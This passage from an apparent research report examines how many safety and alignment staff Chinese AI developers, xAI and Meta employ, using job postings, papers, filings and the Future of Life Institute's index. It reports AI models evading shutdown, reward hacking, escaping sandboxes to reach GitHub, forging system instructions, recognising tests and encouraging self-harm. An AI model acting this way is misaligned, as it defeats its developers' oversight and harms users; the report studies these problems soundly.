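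It has been harder to get such risks into the binding rules. Concordia AI notes that a technical document TC260 published in February 2024 referred to "long-term risks" such as deception and self-replication. The first draft of the national standard based on that document omitted them. In January 2025 TC260 circulated a list of possible future standards, including some on loss of control and cyberattacks. These standards may never be issued, so companies have little reason to hire staff to meet them.

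In the December 2024 version of the industry pledge, companies promised to assess "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, which is the closest the text comes to loss of control. The July 2025 version drops that phrase and adds a promise to prevent misuse in high-risk situations. Elmgren and colleagues describe the new version as putting slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. This is fair for misuse, but the text became weaker on loss of control. Nothing published explains the change, so the drafters may only have been tidying up the wording.

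The same month, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference found the plan's safety proposals detailed but their implementation unclear.

CAICT's January 2026 report goes furthest. It describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model avoided being shut down in 7 of 100 runs, and it recommends testing models for deception, for example by disguising a test as an ordinary task. CAICT and the industry alliance have also added a section on frontier risks to their safety benchmark. A developer that followed the report's advice would need people with alignment skills. But CAICT is a think tank, and a company can ignore its advice and still get its chatbot approved.

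The regulators' priorities do not appear to have changed. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the following year's conference, found that they were still mainly concerned with information security and political content. It judged that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win their support, and that cooperation against criminals who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks was more likely. If so, Chinese companies may face demands for biologists and security specialists before any for alignment researchers.

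### Converging, or using the same word?

Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, reads the December 2024 pledge as a sign that Chinese and Western companies are converging. Both the Chinese pledge and the Seoul commitments include testing by simulated attack, openness about a model's limits, and internal structures for safety. Some of the wording is identical, which suggests that the Chinese drafters worked from the Seoul text. Singer adds that an earlier pledge from the same alliance foreshadowed Chinese regulation of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so this one might also become law.

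He does not claim that the two are the same. The Seoul commitments focus on red lines that a model must not cross, while the Chinese pledge has more on data, infrastructure and open-source models.

China Media Project objects that the shared term "AI safety" covers different aims. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the technical standard, which has a long list of political risks. They therefore probably took "AI safety" in the pledge to mean much the same as it does in the standard, where the party's security comes first.

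The group also asked three chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, a request that is harmless by most standards but sensitive in China. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes and added remarks about national unity.

These answers show that political control of chatbots works, which Singer would probably not dispute. They don't show that the same companies neglect bioweapons or deception, because a model can censor its answers about Xinjiang and also refuse to help make a virus. Singer's evidence is similarly limited because he compares promises, and two companies can make the same promise but hire very different people to fulfil it.

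China Media Project has the better argument about what most anquan staff do. Companies must run the political tests but not the frontier ones, so a company short of people will do the political tests first. Singer may still be right about the direction of change, but in a later, more cautious article, he, Elmgren and Guest conclude that frontier safety in China comes second to development and economic growth.

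Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. A signatory could publish how many of its test questions concern political content and how many concern weapons or deception. It could also describe a release that it delayed because of a frontier risk when no regulator had asked it to. A breakdown of the anquan team by task would be the most useful. If 45 people on a team of 50 reviewed content and five tested whether the model resists shutdown, the company would have a small frontier safety team inside a large compliance operation, and both readings would be partly right. No signatory is known to have published such a breakdown.

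## Job postings, papers and company filings from Chinese developers

The best public evidence of alignment work at Chinese developers is in their technical papers. At least five of the six companies have written about models that cheat during training, so somebody at each of those five works on the problem. The papers don't show whether it is anyone's main job. Job adverts might show this, but the largest study of them did not count safety jobs.

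### Epoch AI's 1,604 postings

On 23 June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI took a snapshot of the job postings on the careers sites of Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) used the postings to infer what the companies were building and what was holding them back.

The analysis covers where the jobs were (63% of the adverts listed Beijing), how much experience applicants needed, and whether three of the start-ups were recruiting for business sales or marketing. A table at the end shows which companies had adverts in each of eight areas, including coding, robotics, speech and companion chatbots.

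The table has no row for safety, and the article mentions AI safety only in a remark about Anthropic. The study therefore neither finds nor rules out safety hiring at any of the six companies. Its focus was commercial strategy, and a company could have had ten alignment vacancies without changing any of the tallies. The article might well have mentioned a big safety recruitment drive, but it could easily have left out two or three safety posts among 1,604.

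They also found that the Chinese companies asked for an average of 1.6 years' experience, against 5.5 at the leading American labs, and that nearly a fifth of the Chinese companies' engineering adverts were for campus recruits. ByteDance runs a programme for campus recruits called Top Seed. Counting alignment adverts would miss a graduate who joined through a general programme and then spent two years working on alignment.

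### What an empty search would show

DeepSeek promised in December 2024 to set up a safety team or an equivalent. It had 47 job adverts in Epoch's snapshot, and reading them all would show whether any were for safety work.

If 3% of the company's jobs were safety jobs, the chance that none of the 47 adverts would be for one is 0.97 to the power of 47, or about 24%, so finding none would be unremarkable. If the share were 6%, the chance would fall to about 5%, so finding none would be fairly good evidence against a share that high.

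| Safety posts as a share of all posts | Chance of finding none in 47 independent adverts | Chance if the adverts reflect only 15 hiring decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62% | 86% |
| 3% | 24% | 63% |
| 6% | 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 21% |

The middle column treats the 47 adverts as independent, but they are not. A single budget decision may determine whether a manager posts three adverts for alignment researchers in the same week or none at all. Companies also hire in waves. DeepSeek was advertising for data centre staff in Inner Mongolia at the time, and a hiring push like that can fill a short careers page with similar jobs.

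The right-hand column shows how much this could matter. The figure of 15 decisions is invented, but any such clustering makes an empty search more likely by chance, and so less informative than the simple formula implies.

Reading all 1,604 adverts would be a much stronger test. About 48 would be for safety work at a 3% rate. Even if the adverts reflected only 200 separate decisions, the chance of finding none would be about 0.2%. But finding none would be evidence about the six companies as a group, and DeepSeek accounts for less than 3% of the adverts.

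Vacancies can also rise when staff numbers fall. A company that has just lost its safety team may advertise several jobs, as xAI reportedly did, while a stable team of ten has no vacancies.

### Searching the adverts in Chinese

Wu and colleagues analysed job adverts in Chinese and English. Someone could search the same careers sites for safety jobs, but the obvious Chinese search terms would also return many unrelated ones.

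| Term | What the searcher wants | What else it can match |
|---|---|---|
| 对齐 (*duiqi*) | Alignment of models | Matching images with text; office slang for getting colleagues to agree |
| 安全 (*anquan*) | AI safety | Network security, data protection, political content |
| 红队 (*hongdui*) | Testers who attack a model | Testers who attack the company's own network |

A posting for an alignment job can also omit all three terms. For example, a company might advertise for a post-training engineer and explain only in the interview that the work is mostly stopping the model from lying.

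The duties in a job posting are a better guide to the work than the title, since an "anquan algorithm engineer" could build filters for banned topics or test AI agents that hide their mistakes.

ByteDance's "AI data and safety" department has a misleading name. The company formed it as a top-level department in August 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), which relied on a Chinese report by IT Home. The department grew out of a global data team from 2023, and its reported duties are finding, generating and cleaning training data, setting standards for it and checking its quality. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, which is closer to trust and safety than to alignment.

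In October the newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, had a headline about "Bytedance's new safety department". If this is the same unit, the headline omits "data" from its name, and someone who read only the headline could easily count hundreds of data workers as safety staff.

The department may still matter for safety because staff who choose training data can remove instructions for making weapons before a model learns them. It also reportedly has the same rank as Seed, which builds the models, so its head may have more independence than a safety manager inside Seed. TechNode does not report how many people work in the department or whether they can delay a release.

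### What the companies' papers disclose

Developers increasingly train their models as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. They usually do this in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that the agent is not supposed to leave. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, compared what Chinese companies disclosed in 2026 about agents that misbehaved in sandboxes. The common problem was reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended.

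- DeepSeek disclosed the most. Its model got through to the code-sharing site GitHub even though DeepSeek had denied it access by other routes. It also tried to forge official system instructions, and it brought down internal systems.
- Z.ai reported that agents used the network access they had in the sandbox to look for answers outside the test. It also kept a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, but later took the list down. Its website now says that future findings will go through state databases.
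- Moonshot wrote that its Kimi K3 model sometimes crashed the company's systems in early tests, because more capable agents explore more aggressively. It did not mention agents leaving the sandbox to find answers. When an American start-up, Frontier Security, tested K3 in a sandbox with access to selected websites, the model went straight to GitHub.
- Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper in June on how to reward coding agents reliably, and concluded that reward hacking is not a bug that engineers can patch. In September another Alibaba paper compared Qwen3.8 with rival models and reported that it, too, had tried to leave the sandbox for answers.
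- MiniMax described reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in realistic chatbots, but not whether its agents had tried to leave a sandbox.

Colville does not discuss ByteDance's papers.

Finding and fixing reward hacking is alignment work, so the papers are good evidence that these companies do it. But they are poor evidence of dedicated alignment staff, because a coding model that cheats is also a bad product, and the person who fixes it may be an engineer whose main job is to make the model better at coding.

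How much a company discloses is also a poor guide to the size of its team. DeepSeek was the most open of the five, yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it one of three failing grades. MiniMax may have left out sandbox escapes because nobody looked for them, or because somebody did and the company chose not to publish the result.

General statements by the companies add little to the evidence on staffing. DeepSeek says it carries out safety assessments and red-team tests throughout development and uses safety data in training, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. The statement is consistent with the earlier report of a 20-person group at DeepSeek that wrote safety questions, but it does not include a headcount.

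### How often they publish safety tests

The American research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including all six discussed here, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result for the specific model in 31 cases (3.6%), according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of the 31 had a result available by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 probably came with general safety claims, which the firm did not accept as results.

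Baptista's *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, Reuters' machine-translated French version of the article, contains the same figures in nearly the same words, so the two articles count as one source. Both make clear that the companies may have run tests without publishing them.

The figures from Concordia AI's July 2026 survey of ten major Chinese companies look much better. Five of the companies had recently published a safety evaluation along with a model, though not for every model, according to a summary of the survey in *Nathan Goes to China*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode by Nathan Labenz.

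The two figures, half of the companies and 3.6% of the releases, are consistent. If ten companies each released 100 models, and five of them each published tests for six models, half the companies would have published tests, but for only 3% of all the models. SemiAnalysis' total averages about 95 models per company, so it must include many minor versions. It also includes models from as early as 2021, before most people had used a chatbot.

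One engineer can run a public safety benchmark in a few days, so neither figure measures staffing. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities across cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. These tests are harder and need specialists, so their absence from the public record is more telling. It could mean that the companies have few such specialists or that they don't publish their results.

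Labenz spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and thought afterward that established groups such as Alibaba did more safety work than the start-ups, which were racing to catch up. His evidence is mostly private conversations that he can't attribute. One large company, which he doesn't name, brought its "head of AI security" to a meeting and insisted that it cared about catastrophic risks. The Chinese title probably contained the word anquan, which can mean either "safety" or "security", so we can't infer much from it about what that person's staff do.

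### Who writes the safety papers

Concordia AI has also surveyed safety research in China since 2023. For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it collected papers on frontier model safety that had substantial Chinese authorship and looked at the last two or three authors listed on each, who usually guide the work in this field. It counted a group as "key" if at least one of the group's researchers appeared in those positions on at least three of these papers.

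Eleven groups qualified, most of them in universities. The previous edition listed 13, but Concordia had since tightened its criteria. It dropped five groups, combined two at Tsinghua University into one entry and added four, including ByteDance's Responsible AI team.

ByteDance is on the list, but Concordia left it off the chart of where the groups were based because researchers in the United States had done the relevant work. In 2024, one of the most visible safety research teams at a Chinese developer was therefore at least partly based in the United States. Its US researchers would count toward ByteDance's alignment staff but not toward the number of alignment staff in China.

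The team's work isn't clearly alignment either. It published papers on watermarking, which marks text as machine-written, and on unlearning, which removes selected knowledge from a trained model. Concordia classes unlearning as alignment, but under the narrower definition used for the other companies, removing a model's knowledge of how to grow a virus is closer to frontier safety.

Concordia's threshold suits academics better than companies. Five engineers at a company could each lead two papers and still not qualify as a key group, and a company team that published nothing would not appear at all. The list is useful for finding safety researchers, but a developer's absence from it doesn't show that the developer has none.

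Joint papers also complicate author counts. Researchers at Peking University and Tencent's WeChat AI studied hidden "backdoors" in AI agents. Tsinghua and Ant Group, a financial technology affiliate of Alibaba, published a security framework for the agent software OpenClaw, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Suppose a joint paper has eight authors: six at the university, one company employee and one student interning at the company. The company's contribution could reasonably be counted as one or two people, but a careless count would make it eight.

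The number of papers has grown quickly. The 2024 edition reported nearly 15 a month over the previous half-year, up from six a month in the seven months before that. Labenz, citing Concordia's online database, puts the figure for mid-2026 at 50 to 60. He describes the 2023 level as "a couple" a month, well below the six in Concordia's earlier report. Concordia may have changed its criteria since then, so the exact rate of growth is uncertain.

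His episode notes do not include a new count of key groups. The figure of 11 dates from May 2024 and is probably too low, because about four times as many papers now appear each month.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory and other state-backed institutes

Universities and state-backed institutes do much of the research in China that companies and nonprofits would do in the United States. The most important institute is Shanghai AI Laboratory. It has a programme for safe and trustworthy AI and accounts for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. At the mid-2026 rate, that would be five or six papers a month.

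The laboratory wrote SALAD-Bench, a set of safety tests that includes questions on biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, as Elmgren and colleagues reported. The framework described in detail how to monitor these risks, and the two organisations published results from their own evaluations alongside it.

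However, IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes the laboratory as a government-backed institution that primarily supports the Chinese AI industry and technical breakthroughs, so safety is not its main purpose. It also builds its own models, called InternLM. Some of its safety work is hard to classify. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three leading researchers, praises the laboratory's tests for dangerous capabilities. But it finds that the training of SafeWork-R1, the laboratory's attempt at a safe-by-design model, doesn't obviously differ from ordinary training, and that related projects deal with matters such as saving computing power.

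None of these researchers should count as staff of Alibaba, DeepSeek or the other four companies, because the laboratory employs them and sets their priorities. They can test a company's published model and report that it helps with weapons, but they can't order the company to retrain it. Like Meta's outside consultants, they have less chance than employees to catch a problem during training.

Their work may nevertheless affect how many people the companies hire. The state think tank CAICT invited Chinese companies to register their models for its 2026 safety evaluations, which it planned to run in June and July before issuing certificates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). A company that can get a certificate this way has less reason to build a large testing team of its own. Labenz suspects that many Chinese companies regard setting safety standards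 as the government's job, which would also give them less reason to build such teams.

Adding up the staff of the institutes could count some people twice. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls CnAISDA China's self-described counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. ChinaTalk reports that the people in it already work elsewhere, including at Tsinghua and CAICT. Similarly, Zhou Bowen runs Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs the AI safety working group of the standards committee TC260.

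A ChinaTalk writer who used to live in Beijing met many people there who wanted to work on AI safety full-time, but found only a handful of positions outside poorly funded PhDs. This is one person's impression, and the article is mainly about independent organisations. Still, if companies had been hiring alignment researchers in large numbers, those people would probably have heard about it.

### The Hong Kong filings

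Z.ai and MiniMax trade on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so they have to disclose more than a private company would. A Hong Kong prospectus normally includes a table of employees by function at a stated date, and the directors take responsibility for its accuracy, which makes it far more reliable than a figure from an anonymous former employee. The prospectuses and later annual reports would show whether either company lists safety staff separately.

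A staffing table without a row for alignment staff would prove very little about how many a company has. A company with 800 employees might list 600 in research and development, 120 in sales and 80 in administration, and the table would be the same whether it had no alignment researchers, 6 or 60. A row labelled *anquan* ("safety" or "security") would be more informative, but it would still be unclear how many of those people review political content.

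Keyword searches of annual reports can also mislead. Hong Kong's rules on environmental and social reporting include a topic called health and safety, which concerns accidents at work, so a search for "safety" or "anquan" could return the number of days lost to injuries.

The companies' sources of revenue suggest roughly what kind of safety staff each one needs. About 70% of MiniMax's revenue in 2024 and 2025 came from consumer products, such as the companion app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo, according to Wu and colleagues. A business like that needs people to moderate what users create, as X does. Z.ai made 73.7% of its 2025 revenue from models that run on its customers' own infrastructure. It probably can't monitor or stop conversations with those models, so it has to build safety into the model or leave it to the customer. This gives Z.ai a stronger commercial reason to employ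 people who work on the model's behaviour, though it may not have done so.

### What an English-only search misses

Chinese researchers publish many of their technical papers in English, so an English-only search will find scientists more easily than compliance staff, who are more likely to appear in Chinese job adverts and regulatory notices. It may also miss whole institutions. In July 2026 Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua's College of AI. He and his team later searched for coverage in both languages and found only the university's own announcement, in Chinese.

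Public debate in China is similarly hard to follow from outside. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches to domestic audiences that nobody promoted in English. The American debate is easier to follow from China. Labenz met with one large Chinese technology company that has an AI agent read the American debate on AI safety and write a report on it every day.

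Different Chinese names can have the same spelling in the Latin alphabet, so two researchers whose names are written differently in Chinese may both appear as "Wang Wei" in English-language papers. Someone counting distinct authors from those papers could mistake them for one person and undercount.

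## Outside ratings and the dispute over separate safety teams

The Future of Life Institute, an outside group that rates AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), asks them how many safety staff they have. Only Z.ai gave a number for the July 2026 edition, the latest found. Musk rejects the question's premise because he holds that safety is everyone's job at xAI. Meta made a milder version of the same argument when it split up its Responsible AI team in 2023.

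### How the index makes its grades

The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. For the July edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best. They had written descriptions of what each grade required, but decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

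| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score | Answered the 2026 survey | What the index records about a safety team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Two team names, no number |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes | A "Safety Center" with "10+" technical staff |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No | A team for the Qwen models and a company security team |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No | "No evidence of a meaningful safety team" |
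| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No | Nothing |

Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3 and a D- is worth 0.7. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a reprinted AFP story, puts DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, but the index ranks Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth.

ByteDance, MiniMax and Moonshot are not in the index. The institute chose companies partly by their April ranking on a public leaderboard of model performance, so a company's absence is not evidence about its safety work.

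The rating is also slanted. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Z.ai's chief executive signed the letter. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, the advocacy group whose website quoted a letter criticising xAI's safety record. Mistral, the French company that came last, told AFP that the framework did not suit its way of developing models. Mistral lets anyone download and modify its models, as do the three Chinese companies in the index.

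### The survey question about staff

In its survey, the institute asks each company to list the teams that work primarily on technical safety research and estimate the number of full-time technical staff on each. Companies must distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research and count each person once, under their main team. Full answers from every company would come close to a count of dedicated safety staff.

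Z.ai wrote that its Safety Center works on immediate product safety, such as filters and preventing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Most of this work is closer to frontier safety or to trust and safety than to alignment, so Z.ai might still have no dedicated alignment staff. The "10+" figure could mean 11 people or 40.

However, in another answer, Z.ai said that before releasing its current model it had trained a version to excel at a dangerous task, to see how capable it could become. It gave the area as "deceptive alignment / autonomy". Deceptive alignment means that a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. If the answer is accurate, somebody at Z.ai does work close to alignment, perhaps outside the Safety Center. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

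Meta named the two teams that had signed its April safety report and gave no number. OpenAI and Anthropic also listed teams without numbers.

The reviewers' remark about xAI describes only what they had seen, and xAI had sent them nothing, so it is not a finding about the company. They probably also knew the Washington Post's figure, so the remark does not independently confirm it.

The grades also cannot serve as indirect evidence of staffing. The reviewers slightly raised the safety-framework grades of Z.ai and Alibaba for having dedicated safety teams, so any correlation between safety teams and better grades would partly reflect how the reviewers graded.

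SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, publishes a separate rating, last updated in July 2026. It assesses companies' safety frameworks under four headings: how a company identifies risks, what thresholds it sets, how it reduces the risks and who is responsible. Because SaferAI rates documents, a company with 50 safety researchers and no published framework could score lower than one with two researchers and a well-drafted policy.

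The institute's experts scored the framework grades themselves, using SaferAI's indicators and drawing on SaferAI's evidence. They gave Meta a C-, xAI a D, Z.ai and Alibaba a D-, and DeepSeek an F. If SaferAI ranked the companies in the same order, that would be weak confirmation, since both ratings would rest on much of the same evidence.

### What a missing answer costs

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the same edition in which it stopped answering the survey. It had answered for the December 2025 edition, when five of the eight companies took part, as Cumming (2025), in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, reported.

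Not answering the survey directly lowers a company's grade only slightly. Answering is one of ten indicators in one of six domains, so with equal weights it makes up a sixtieth of the overall grade. Getting an A instead of an F on that indicator would raise the overall score by about 0.07 points. xAI missed a D- by 0.05 points, so completing the survey might just have saved it from a failing grade, but it would still have placed seventh.

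The indirect loss of points could be larger because the answers also serve as evidence in other domains. Nearly half the survey concerns whistleblowing, which accounts for three of the four indicators in the governance domain. Meta got a D+ in that domain and xAI got an F. If full answers had raised xAI to Meta's grade, it would have gained up to 0.22 points. Even on these generous assumptions, adding the 0.07 would have put xAI at about 0.94, in fifth place, just ahead of Z.ai but well behind Meta.

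A comparison with the previous edition suggests that the real effect was smaller. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave xAI a C for information sharing and a D for governance, and by July 2026 these grades had fallen to a D and an F. But Z.ai, which did answer in 2026, also fell in these domains, from C- to D and from D to F, as did Alibaba and DeepSeek. The reviewers may have become stricter, or the companies may have got worse, but xAI's failure to answer can explain only part of its decline.

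xAI's silence may also have left a mistake uncorrected. The institute's evidence sheet cites xAI's August 2025 risk framework, although xAI had published a new version on 30 December. The mistake probably did xAI little harm, since the newer version is also vague about who can stop a release.

### The case against a separate team

Meta argued in 2023 that moving responsible AI staff into the generative AI group would bring them closer to product development. In February 2026, the month Jimmy Ba left xAI, Musk wrote on X that "everyone's job is safety" and dismissed a separate safety team as a "fake department with no power" that exists to calm outsiders. He said that neither Tesla nor SpaceX has a safety team, and that Tesla makes the safest car.

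The cryptocurrency site CryptoRank paraphrased him as saying that neither company has a massive, independent safety department. That claim is much easier to defend than the claim that they have no safety team.

Put together, the two companies' arguments run roughly as follows.

1. Most safety problems begin with choices that engineers make while building and training a model.
2. People who work beside those engineers can change the choices earlier and more cheaply than people who review the finished model.
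3. A separate department usually has no power to stop a launch, so it mainly reassures outsiders.
4. Its existence lets everyone else treat safety as another department's problem.
5. Tesla and SpaceX make very safe products without one.
6. An AI company should therefore spread safety work among the people who build its models.

The point about timing is a good one. If an engineer is about to reward a coding model for passing tests, an alignment researcher at the next desk could suggest, that afternoon, a check for models that rewrite the tests. A reviewer who first sees the model three months later would find that it cheats and have to ask for weeks of retraining.

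Musk is also right that some safety departments have little power. Meta's old Responsible AI team, for example, built a fairness tool that product teams could ignore. But a company could also fix this by giving the department power, such as a veto over releases, which Musk's argument does not address.

In March Musk said that xAI "was not built right first time around", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). He was talking about the whole company after a series of departures, so the remark is little evidence that he had changed his mind about safety teams.

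### Owners, managers and specialists

Work that is everyone's responsibility may end up with no one in charge of it. If 20 engineers see Grok give a worrying answer about nerve agents, each can reasonably assume that someone else will report it. xAI seems to have had a similar problem when staff at X could not work out which xAI team to warn about sexual images.

xAI's own commitments do not rely on everyone either. Its framework assigns risks to "risk owners", and it has signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign promise to assign responsibility for severe risks at every level of the organisation and to give the people responsible enough staff, money and computing power. The code's demands, as the Future of Life Institute summarises them, include no minimum number of staff, but they are hard to square with Musk's contempt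 for safety departments. (Meta declined to sign the code.)

Another difficulty is that embedded staff answer to managers whose success depends on launches. If Kim's lawsuit describes it accurately, his dismissal by Ba was an extreme case.

Meta's current framework partly repeats this arrangement. The Chief AI Officer, who leads the building of the models, supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, and Meta deploys a model only with the officer's approval. If the two disagree, the officer therefore appears to have the final say. The framework does require the officer to give the director enough people, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" risk work.

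A separate safety team can face the same pressure. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, although a committee of the board can reverse their decision. Whether safety staff have their own team may therefore matter less than whether they can take a warning to someone who does not depend on the launch.

The reply most relevant to alignment is that research needs specialists, although engineers can share routine checks. Suppose one researcher needs three weeks, or 120 hours, to design a test of whether a model hides its mistakes. If 300 engineers divided that time equally, each would spend 24 minutes on the problem, and none of them would understand it well enough to design the test.

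xAI's own history supports this. Norman Mu, one of the safety leaders who left, wrote in his farewell post that the safety team he led had produced xAI's first risk management framework, its first model cards and several rounds of safety training. If he is right, much of what outsiders can now assess at xAI came from people with a specific responsibility for safety.

By April 2026 Meta again had named safety teams, this time inside the organisation that trains its models. This keeps the specialists together and close to the engineers, and neither side of the dispute has a strong objection to it.

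### Cars and rockets

Tesla and SpaceX almost certainly have safety staff. Tesla has publicised its own crash-test laboratory, whose staff presumably work mainly on safety. US launch rules require a licensed operator to maintain a safety organisation and appoint a safety official for each launch. Musk may have meant only that neither company has one large department with "safety" in its name.

Both companies also have outside regulators. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards for cars and can order recalls. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and can ground a rocket after an accident. If Tesla's engineers overlook a dangerous fault, a regulator may still force the company to fix it.

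AI companies in the United States need no comparable licence to release a chatbot. In the evidence the Future of Life Institute collected, the closest thing to an outside inspection is an Illinois law, SB 315, which requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law, but no inspector has to approve a model before its release. China does require approval, but its tests mostly cover political content.

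Cars are also easier to test than AI models. A crash test gives nearly the same result whoever is watching, whereas Meta's Muse Spark often recognised that it was being tested. Even so, Volkswagen's diesel cars used software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them, and outside researchers helped to expose it.

The comparison with cars works best for hazards that engineers already know how to measure. A car designer can aim for a crash rating, and an AI engineer can aim for a low rate of answers that help with weapons. For alignment, no agreed test shows that a model will behave well when it isn't being monitored, so ordinary engineers have no reliable target. The tests have to be developed first, which is mostly work for specialists.

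### Signs that a small staff is enough

Musk could still be right that xAI needs no large safety team. He could support his case by publishing results.

xAI published the model card for Grok 4 more than a month after launch. A card on launch day would have shown that staff had finished their tests while the results could still affect the release. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's failure to publish "reckless", according to Fortune (2025). Marks works for a competitor, but he gave a specific example of behavior that xAI had not documented. Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving an opinion on political subjects. A few routine questions before launch might have revealed this behavior.

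Tests for dangerous capabilities would show whether a small staff can cover the main risks. The index's reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, including no data on whether its models could carry out AI research. Meta tested more than before but did not test for manipulation of users. The reviewers found almost nothing to assess from the three Chinese companies. These companies may not have run such tests, or they may have kept the results private.

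No company in the index, whatever the size of its safety team, had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the experts assessed. This includes Anthropic and OpenAI. In a human uplift trial, some volunteers attempt part of a dangerous task with a model's help and others attempt it without.

Independent results would be the most convincing because the company does not grade its own work. Meta has the best record of the developers discussed here. It told the institute that it had given at least one outside tester a version of its model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Hidden abilities are easier to find in such a version. Meta also published Apollo Research's unflattering finding about Muse Spark's awareness of tests. But Meta chose the testers, and the reviewers complained that almost no company obtains a fully independent review of its safety tests.

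A company could pass all these checks by hiring consultants, so good results would not prove that two or three employees can do everything, but they would make a low headcount less worrying. If xAI published full results with every major model for a year, and outside testers got similar results, its critics would have to explain what a larger team would add.

So far the evidence suggests the opposite. Users, not xAI's staff, publicized that Grok would digitally undress people in photographs, and xAI tightened its safeguards only afterwards.

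### Large teams and serious incidents

OpenAI and Google have far more safety staff, but they also face lawsuits alleging that their chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before the users died by suicide. In a wrongful-death suit reported in March 2026, the plaintiffs allege that Google's Gemini told a user to stage a "mass casualty attack". Safety staff may have raised concerns that their employers ignored.

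A larger team also does not guarantee that a company keeps its promises. The index's reviewers say Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported their findings. Meta rose two places in the same edition of the index.

A broad count of safety staff can also be a poor predictor of a company's safety performance. Meta has 40,000 safety and security workers, but the reviewers gave it a D- for current harms and cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

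A case at OpenAI shows why counting incidents can mislead. In May 2026 the company disclosed that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of some models during training. This is risky because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide its real reasons. OpenAI said it had corrected the rewards and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Its alignment staff had not prevented the mistake, but a company with nobody checking for such mistakes would probably never have found it, and so would have had nothing to disclose.

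Safety headcounts only partly match the index's grades. Anthropic, which has far more safety staff than xAI, came first, and xAI failed. But *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists twice as many technical safety staff at Google DeepMind as at OpenAI, and OpenAI got the higher score. The figures come from different dates and use different definitions. The reviewers also gave some companies credit for having a safety team, so the match for Anthropic and xAI is partly a result of the grading itself.

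A very low headcount still limits how much safety work a company can do. Three people can't develop new alignment tests, check whether a model helps with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and write up the results before every launch. Once a company has enough staff for this work, its conduct probably depends more on whether its leaders are willing to delay a release when the results are bad.
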